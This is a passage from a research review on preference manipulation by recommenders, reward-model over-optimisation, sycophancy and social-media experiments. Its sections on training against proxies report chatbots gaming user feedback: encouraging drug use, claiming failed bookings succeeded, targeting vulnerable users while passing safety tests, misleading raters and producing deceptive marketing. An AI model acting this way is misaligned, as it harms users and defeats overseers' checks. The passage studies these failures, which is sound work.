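| Thrillers | **12** | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Short videos | 8 | **13** | 18 | 4 |
| A celebrity fan channel | 2 | 11 | **20** | 0 |
| Poetry | 6 | 10 | 14 | **16** |

The initial standard protects him from manipulation, but it would also have stopped him from learning to like anything new. By the same reasoning, a school should never teach a child to enjoy reading. Under the final standard, the best option is whatever makes him easiest to please, however much he would have hated the idea beforehand.

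The current standard becomes worse as the service plans further ahead, though it looks like a fair compromise because nobody overrules the man at any point. A service that planned only one month ahead would recommend thrillers. Over five months, short videos score 40 and the fan channel scores 41, because one unpleasant month leads to four months of devotion. Carroll and colleagues also found that how far ahead a machine optimises affects how much it gains by influencing people, and that shortening this period can only partly solve the problem. They compared eight ways of defining success when preferences can change, and each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be useful. Experimenters have since trained language models that learned to manipulate simulated users, so the concern isn't confined to small examples.

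The reflective standard gives the most attractive answer here. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue for something close to it in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. Meta-preferences are preferences about preferences, and are close to Frankfurt's second-order desires. A guilty pleasure, such as a film someone enjoys but wishes he didn't, involves a meta-preference. One of the two writers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them because he feels he is missing out, so he would welcome a recommender that changed his taste.

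Ashton and Franklin use this to criticise technical remedies for manipulation. One remedy penalises a recommender for shifting people's tastes away from what they would have been under random recommendations. If random recommendations would not have changed the thriller reader's tastes, the penalty would discourage the poetry as well as the fan channel. Another remedy serves people according to the tastes they would have had had they never used the system, and it has much the same drawback as the initial standard. Ashton and Franklin would have the recommender tell the user how a recommendation is likely to change him and ask whether he minds, much as film classifications warn viewers.

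This requires the recommender to predict its own effects, which is difficult. Ashton and Franklin also concede that it could change the user's meta-preferences first. A service might spend a month persuading the man that poetry is pretentious and that fans are the only honest people, and then get his sincere consent to the fan channel. Ashton and Franklin say meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A burger bar, for example, may change what someone wants for lunch without affecting his wish to be healthy. But they consider it an open question how hard it would be for a persistent system to change that wish.

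In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai worried that even well-meant AI systems could offer people new options that some parts of human motivation can't resist, like stronger versions of addictive games and social media. An AI that looks for what people most want searches a huge range of options, few of which existed when human motives developed. Some may appeal to those motives for reasons unrelated to whether they are good. A system that optimises reflective approval runs a similar risk if some arguments persuade people whether or not they are sound. Giving people time to think and outside advice should make this less likely, provided the system isn't also advising them.

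Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should stop treating preferences as a fixed target and try to govern how AI systems change them. They want people to endorse these changes on reflection, and they want the changes not to result from manipulation. They point out that schools and public-health campaigns already shape what people want on purpose, so a ban on all influence would make little sense. But their proposal uses reflective endorsement as one of its tests, so it faces the same difficulty of saying when the person should reflect.

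### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these difficulties arise because preferences are the wrong target. They argue against four assumptions they find throughout AI research: that people behave roughly as if maximising a utility function, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, that an AI serves one person by satisfying that person's preferences, and that it serves many people by satisfying their combined preferences.

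One argument is that a single number can't represent everything a person values. Someone choosing between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may regard neither option as better, without regarding them as equal. Another argument is that people build their preferences out of reasons and values. For example, a man may want to sleep because he will be driving his daughter to school. A model that records only that he prefers sleep can't predict that he will stop minding lost sleep once the school holidays start.

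They would hold AI systems to norms rather than preferences. The norms would suit each system's role, and everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate them. People already judge professionals this way. A good pharmacist follows standards that her customers, doctors and the public can more or less accept. She doesn't sell customers whatever they crave, or try to work out what they would want after years of reflection. Similarly, a video service might have to stop when a user has asked it to, and a general-purpose assistant would have to meet the standard of a good assistant.

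This approach handles some of the earlier problems well. If a service changes the man's tastes until he loves the fan channel, his new enthusiasm doesn't excuse the manipulation, because the norm against it doesn't depend on his tastes. The service also doesn't need a theory of his inner self. People who disagree about what makes a life good can often still agree on what a pharmacist is allowed to do.

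However, someone still has to define a good assistant, and an engineer has to turn that definition into something a machine can follow. If a company trains an assistant on people's ratings of how well it met the norms, the ratings become the proxy objective, and anything raters overlook is exposed to the kind of loss that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. Negotiation also brings preferences back in, because people will argue for what they want, and a company that has spent years shaping its users' tastes may find that they readily accept what it proposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, and they don't claim a decisive argument for any one thesis.

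Their proposal works better where a norm sets a limit rather than a quantity to maximise. An auditor could check from a log whether a feed stopped at the hour the man had chosen at noon, and once the feed has stopped, it can't raise its score any further. It is much harder to check whether an assistant that talks with him all day has been a good one, and anyone who tries will have to choose something to measure.

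## Experiments on AI models trained against a proxy

Chatbot developers usually use people's ratings of answers as the proxy. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce more answers like the ones raters pick. Experimenters can repeat this training many times, optimising harder each time. Researchers have used such experiments to see whether trained models show the proxy failure that the theorems on incomplete objectives predict.

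### From ratings to a reward model

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her short story and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. One possible answer is that the story is brilliant, and another is that the ending doesn't work yet. A rater picks one of the two, and other raters judge thousands of other pairs. They can't judge every answer a chatbot might give, so the developer fits a reward model, which takes a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and produces a score $\hat r(x,y)$. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater picks answer $a$ over answer $b$ with probability

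$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[\hat r(x,a)-\hat r(x,b)]\right)}.$$

If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being picked, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The developer can then use the scores in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores are less reliable for answers unlike those the raters saw, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They maximise

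$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one and $\lambda$ is the price of drift. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which earlier measured the cost of mistaken weights, here measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the model that does best on this objective:

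$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\hat r(x,y)/\lambda\right).$$

Suppose the starting chatbot calls the story brilliant 10% of the time and otherwise criticises the ending, and the reward model scores "brilliant" one point higher. The trained chatbot calls the story brilliant 23% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 86% of the time with $\lambda = 0.25$, and almost always with $\lambda = 0.1$. If the story needs a new ending, the penalty limits how much the reward model's mistake affects what the chatbot tells the woman, but it doesn't correct the mistake.

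### Over-optimisation curves

Finding the point where further training does harm requires knowing how good the answers really are, and paying people to judge them at every stage is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a chatbot against each of them. This let them compare the proxy's score with the gold score at every stage.

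They found *over-optimisation*, which means pushing a proxy past the point at which further gains in it make the true outcome worse. The proxy score went on rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the gold scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

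Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly it later declines. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The table uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and calculates drift under best-of-n from the formula $d^2 = \log n - (n-1)/n$.

| Answers to choose from | Drift, $d^2$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
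| 148 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

With these values, choosing from 22,000 answers gives the user a result no better than choosing from six. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for 60,000 before running that experiment.

With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined less afterwards. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of drift. The drift penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given amount of drift. It worked like stopping the training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training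 settings.

Random error that follows a bell curve, the benign case that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe, would not produce such a fall by itself. Gao and colleagues think the decline came mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The chatbot will then write answers longer than anyone wants, a problem the researchers had seen in other experiments.

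One response is to collect fresh comparisons as the chatbot changes. By their formula, splitting the same total drift into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. They derived this from the curve and did not test it.

### Later tests of the curves

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

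Aouad and colleagues returned to best-of-n to measure how much additional data helps, since the 2022 experiments had produced no clean formula for this. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score achieved with each one. With $M$ comparisons, that peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. If the square-root formula held indefinitely, it would take about 1.2 billion comparisons to repeat the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000.

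Their theory suggests why. If the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the drift allowed and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, further drift can't raise the limit and may lead to over-optimisation, so a developer should let drift grow only with the logarithm of the data. Aouad and colleagues did not use human raters or train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. They selected from, or reweighted, a fixed pool of answers.

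Developers can also train several reward models and combine them in an *ensemble*. One cautious rule is to give each answer the lowest score that any of the models assigns to it. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which such methods reduced over-optimisation, including one from 2023 whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. An ensemble can't remove an error that all its members share, such as one learned from raters who favoured flattering answers.

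### Whether raters teach models to flatter

The gold model is correct by definition, but human raters can be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that raters may pick answers that only appear to give them what they want, and that the experiments can't capture this. Many researchers have blamed raters' choices for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025.

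*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an influential early test, used 23 features of each pair of answers in Anthropic's published ratings to predict which one the rater had chosen. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs.

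Sometimes agreement is appropriate, though. If the woman's story is good, the chatbot should tell her so. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated cases where the chatbot should agree from cases where it should correct the user. They had a language model grade how agreeable each answer was in three sets of human ratings, HH-RLHF (the Anthropic data), Chatbot Arena (where members of the public vote) and Community Alignment (which has raters in five countries).

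| Ratings | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Part of the gap came from valid claims, which deserved agreement. For moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple story that raters generally like flattery and so teach it to models. The result depends on who the raters are, what they see and what they are instructed to do.

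However, even a weak preference can matter, because optimisation amplifies it. Leaving ties aside, the HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable answer 1.43 times as often as the less agreeable one. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a lead of about 0.35 points. If a reward model learned nothing else from the data and gave "brilliant" that lead, the chatbot would go from calling the story brilliant 10% of the time to 14% with $\lambda = 1$, and to 79% with $\lambda = 0.1$. A real reward model learns many other things, some of which count against flattery.

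Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, testing three small open models after each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text (pre-training), then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and preference training usually follows. The table shows the models' sycophancy scores on requests for personal advice, which measure behaviours such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting a doubtful premise.

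| Model | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all of the increase in sycophancy came before preference training. The researchers also tested whether the models agreed with users' opinions and how they responded when a user disputed a correct answer. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training.

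The pattern varied across tests. When users disputed correct answers, all three models backed down most often right after pre-training. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a final training stage that rewards answers a program can verify as correct. That reward doesn't depend on human approval, so sycophancy can grow for reasons other than raters' preference for flattery.

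Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Supervised fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as preference data did overall, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. But in all three model families, the answers that preference training favours activated the direction more than the answers it discourages.

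This evidence doesn't fully rule out raters as a source of the sycophancy. More powerful models that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so raters' tastes may have entered through those examples. The three models are also small, and their preference stages used direct methods. None of them went through long reinforcement learning against a reward model of human ratings, where over-optimisation would be most likely. Even so, the results mean that a developer who cleans up only the preference data may leave most of the sycophancy in place.

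Some developers use a language model as the rater, and the written criteria they give it also affect the result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against such a judge. The model's inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they suppressed them. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the result in both directions. They found a larger effect without any further training: placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points across 14 models.

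### Training on simulated users' approval

Developers can collect free feedback by letting users rate a chatbot's answers with a thumbs up or down. Unlike paid raters, who usually judge answers to other people's questions, these users rate answers to their own, so the chatbot may be flattering the person who rates it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains on such ratings. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users.

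They built four environments:

- In therapy-talk, users want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approve when the chatbot supports them.
- In booking-assistance, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating on hearing of it.
- In action-advice, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who go ahead enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
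- In political-questions, users approve when the chatbot agrees with them.

Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It left out the dangers of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after this training.

Real people who ask for help with an addiction often want the truth, so the researchers then made only a small minority of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would still reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that the gameable users were gullible.

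An invented example shows how this strategy raises the average rating. Suppose users give +1 to answers they like and −1 to answers they don't, and that 2% of them like harmful encouragement while 98% like honest advice. A chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 0.96, one that encourages harm in everyone averages −0.96, and one that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it likes averages 1. Targeting gains only 0.04 over honesty with everyone in this example, but the trained chatbot still learned to target.

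One of the two main remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing standard safety examples into the training data, in some runs as up to 75% of it. The chatbot's behaviour in therapy conversations hardly improved, but it did better on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked. The tests were poor at detecting the problem even without the added safety examples. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model.

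The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard harmful ones before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried several versions, and none was clearly best. Filtering often reduced the harm, but in booking-assistance it led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and use the subtler tactic of talking users out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In therapy-talk, some borderline conversations passed the filter, and the chatbot could still learn from them to encourage harm.

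The researchers also asked trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. The models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, but the result means a monitor can't treat a stated concern for the user's welfare as a sign that the advice is safe.

The experimenters wrote the rules for when simulated users gave approval, including for harmful help, and they concede that action-advice is unrealistic. They also chose the 2% figure, which isn't an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable. The chatbot learned from the ratings to tell the two groups apart and to replace lies with subtler steering, without being programmed to do either.

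### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences to study competition. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. The model wrote two versions of each item, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies who said which they preferred and why. One training method used only the winning versions. Another, called text feedback, also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

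A second language model then checked for false or harmful content. The table shows some of the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and fault | Model | Gain in points | Faulty before | Faulty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
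| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these two Llama figures come from different training methods. With text feedback, sales rose by 5.9 points and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. With the simpler method, sales rose by 6.3 points and deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The abstract's election figures likewise combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Its social media figures do come from the same model and training method. Disinformation nearly tripled for Qwen but fell by 29% for Llama.

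Some of the percentages also make small changes look large. The researchers tested each model on 1,024 products, so the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation means about 27 faulty pitches, up from 23. The detector flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, so the model must have made most of its 5.9-point gain by becoming more persuasive in ways other than misrepresentation.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populist language again increased, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. Their conclusion that competition "consistently erodes alignment" is stronger than these results support. The experiments show that training a model to win can make it less truthful even when its instructions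 forbid that, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the task and the audience.

### A simulated lonely user

The simulations by Williams and by El and Zou end after a message or a short conversation, but much of the worry about engagement is about its effects on people over months. In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated a person whose loneliness drifts over time. They trained some agents to maximise engagement and others to maximise long-term well-being. The agents trained on engagement kept offering immediate relief and did not reduce the underlying loneliness.

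The harm in this result was built into the simulator, where repeated short-term comfort adds to a running total of harm. Suppose that comforting the person earns 3 points of engagement a day and adds 1 to the harm, while encouraging him to ring a friend earns 1 point and makes him less lonely. Over 30 days, an agent that maximises engagement will comfort him every day, earning 90 points and adding 30 to the harm. If the simulator were instead designed so that regular comfort gave him the confidence to ring his friends, the same agent would still comfort him every day, but this would help him.

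The simulation clearly illustrates how an engagement target can go wrong if comfort does harm in the long run. Trials with chatbot users are needed to find out whether comfort harms real people in this way, and which of them it harms. Adorno and colleagues present the work as a case study and use it to argue for training on well-being, or on rewards inferred from people, rather than on engagement.

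### What stand-ins cannot show about people

A gold reward model is also a model trained on ratings. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy and its gold standard may share mistakes that a person would notice. If both score confident nonsense highly, a model that produces more of it will appear to improve. The true peak could then come earlier than the measured one, and a developer who trained up to the measured peak would have gone too far.

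Simulated users can sometimes predict real choices. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, which is 6.2 points above an even split and close to the 5.9 points in the simulation. The check covered only one task and one model, and it measured only what would make people buy. One pitch from the text-feedback model said that a protective case for a smartwatch was silicone, which the product description did not mention. A buyer who later found that the case wasn't silicone might have preferred the plainer pitch. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications, which might make a model trained on their feedback more honest than one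 trained in simulation.

Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbots on real users, because repeated rounds of deployment would be costly and encouraging people to harm themselves could be unethical. They point to a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which models learned to mislead human raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. This result supports the general mechanism with real people, though much less was at stake.

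Simulations also leave out effects on users' lives outside the conversation, such as lost sleep, neglected friends or later regret about the time spent, unless a researcher programs them in. Simulated users' preferences change only by rules that someone has chosen, so they can't provide evidence of how often real services shift people's preferences. Researchers need experiments with real people to measure that.

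## Experiments with people who use feeds

Researchers can change what a feed offers, record what people do with it, and ask them afterwards whether they are glad they did it. The main experiments have lasted from one sitting to a few months.

### Articles people want and articles they wish they wanted

Someone reading the news may want to read about a paternity scandal but wish she wanted to read about managing her savings. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built a recommender for each kind of preference. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, people rated how much they "actually" wanted to read it, how much they would "ideally" want to, and how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict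 both kinds of preference for ten of the articles from people's read-now and save-for-later answers on the other 42.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 articles and received a recommendation from the remaining ten. They were randomly assigned to get the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one of the ten. For many people the first two were the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. Everyone read the recommended article, including those who would have preferred to risk getting a different one.

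| Outcome (ratings out of 7) | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

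Choosing an article is a sign of wanting it, enjoyment is liking, and feeling better off is close to approving. The recommender built on actual preferences did better on wanting and liking, while the other did better on approving. These readers were unlike the cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a drug they didn't enjoy. They liked the articles that tempted them but approved less of having read them. A company that replaced its click counts with a survey about enjoyment would still have picked the same recommender.

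Both recommenders beat a random choice of article on every measure. People therefore reported some benefit from the recommender that catered to their actual preferences, but more from the one that catered to their ideals.

The gap between the two is probably smaller in an ordinary feed, because the researchers picked ten articles whose actual and ideal ratings were far apart. The experiment also covered one article in one sitting, and feeling better off just after reading about savings doesn't mean anyone saved more. Participants only had to say what they would pay, and in a pilot study nearly half said they would pay nothing.

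It is also unclear how well the first recommender represents a commercial feed. Khambatta and colleagues checked their models on those of the original 898 people for whom the two recommendations would have differed. On a 100-point scale, the ideal recommender's choice scored about 15 points higher on ideal preference than the actual recommender's choice, which scored only about 4 points higher on actual preference. A video service with years of a viewer's behaviour to learn from could presumably find something much more tempting. That might widen the gap in clicks well beyond 12 percentage points, and we can't tell from the experiment how people would then feel about their time.

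### A lock that people set for themselves

The man who scrolls in bed might want to set a lock at noon that will keep him out of his app at one in the morning. Gruber and Köszegi treated smokers' demand for such devices as evidence of inconsistent preferences. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment that offered people such a device. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

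A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits for any other app on the phone, which took effect the next day. When an app's time ran out, it shut, and most participants could not override this immediately. Over 12 weeks, people with access to the tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six kinds of app than people without it, a fall of 16%. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% of those with access set ones tight enough to affect their use and kept them into the final weeks. Given a choice between the tool and various sums of money, participants gave up $4.20 on average to have it for three more weeks.

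People sometimes accept such tools to please an experimenter or because they have misunderstood the offer. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used the limits most tended to report more interest in cutting down. But the surveys guided participants to set limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect the tool would have had less effect without this guidance.

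The experimenters gave participants different versions of the tool. Some could extend a limit at once, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, explains the reasoning behind the delay. If temptation fades quickly, someone deciding whether to watch more videos in a few minutes will choose more as he would have earlier in the day. He can still get back in after the wait if he has an urgent message. The limits built into most phones can be overridden immediately, and nobody yet knows how long the wait should be.

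### How the researchers estimated overuse

A second random draw decided who would receive a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The same people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, as would be expected if use were habitual.

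The participants knew about the bonus three weeks before it began. A consistent planner of the kind Becker and Murphy describe would start cutting down at once, as he would before an announced tax. The participants' early reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for such a person, and may have been zero. Yet they correctly predicted how much lower their use would remain after the payments ended. They seem to have understood that the apps were habit-forming but not to have taken this into account when they used them.

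They also knew roughly how much time they would spend. People in the control group underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. Kleinberg and colleagues' session model assumes that users foresee how a visit will go, and these adults nearly did so for their total time.

The researchers' best-known figure is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. It comes from a model that combines the 22 minutes a day that people cut when they had the limit tool with the effect of habit. Allcott and colleagues assume that the tool removed all self-control problems, which is cautious, because the true figure would be higher if any remained. A rough calculation from the published numbers shows how much habit adds. A temporary cut of 56 minutes led to further cuts of 19 and then 12 minutes. If later cuts keep shrinking at the same rate, they total about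 52 minutes, or 0.92 of a minute for each minute of the original cut. Someone who used 22 minutes less in every period would therefore end up about 42 minutes below their old level. The full model, which assumes among other things that habits fade at a constant rate, gives 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

Participants vary widely around the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

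The estimate comes from people who answered advertisements for a study early in the pandemic. Reweighting the sample to resemble the US population by age, income and similar characteristics raises the estimate. But people who already worried about their phone use may have been more likely to sign up, which would make the estimate too high, and reweighting can't correct for that. The experiment also took place before short videos spread across most platforms, so the figure could be quite different now.

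### Well-being after using less

The bonus raised participants' overall well-being score by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores differ). The limit tool raised it by 0.04, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Most of the improvement was in concentration and freedom from distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety, but both reduced behaviour people associate with addiction, such as losing sleep to the phone or using it for longer than they intended.

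In deactivation experiments, participants give up a platform for a time. Allcott and Gentzkow have worked on several of these with colleagues. The 2026 brief reports that four weeks without Facebook raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations in a 2020 study, and that an additional five weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations in a 2025 study.

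Whether these effects are small depends on the comparison. A gain of 0.09 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, and 0.05 SD would move them to the 52nd, which hardly anyone would notice. But Allcott and colleagues find that the larger effect is 25 to 40% as large as that of psychological help such as self-help programmes and individual therapy, which is respectable for something free.

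An average gain of 0.09 SD from leaving Facebook could mean that everyone gains a little, or that one person in ten gains 0.9 SD and the rest gain nothing. The second case would justify much more concern about a minority of users, and the large differences in self-control make something like it plausible. People also know whether they have left Facebook, so those who expect to feel better may report that they do. Experiments can't rule this out with a placebo, because there is none for quitting.

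Deactivation also removes one person from a platform while his friends stay on it. If they make their plans there, he may miss out in a way he wouldn't if they had all left together. In a 2025 study by Bursztyn and colleagues, users reported benefiting from social media when each was considered alone, but the overall effect was negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who stayed off the platforms. Some users would rather the platform didn't exist but stay because they fear exclusion. An experiment that deactivates the accounts of scattered individuals may therefore underestimate what a whole group would gain by leaving.

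### Tweets ranked by engagement and by request

A feed can also serve people badly without keeping them on it too long. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied which tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm put at the top. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to reply, retweet, linger or engage in several other ways. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

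The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological list.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

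For tweets in general, Twitter's engagement ranking was slightly better than the chronological list at giving people what they said they wanted. For political tweets it was worse, and the ones it chose also left readers with a lower opinion of the other side. The company's own trials had found that people spent more time on Twitter with the engagement ranking. Time spent therefore favoured that ranking, even though readers' stated preferences favoured the chronological list for political tweets.

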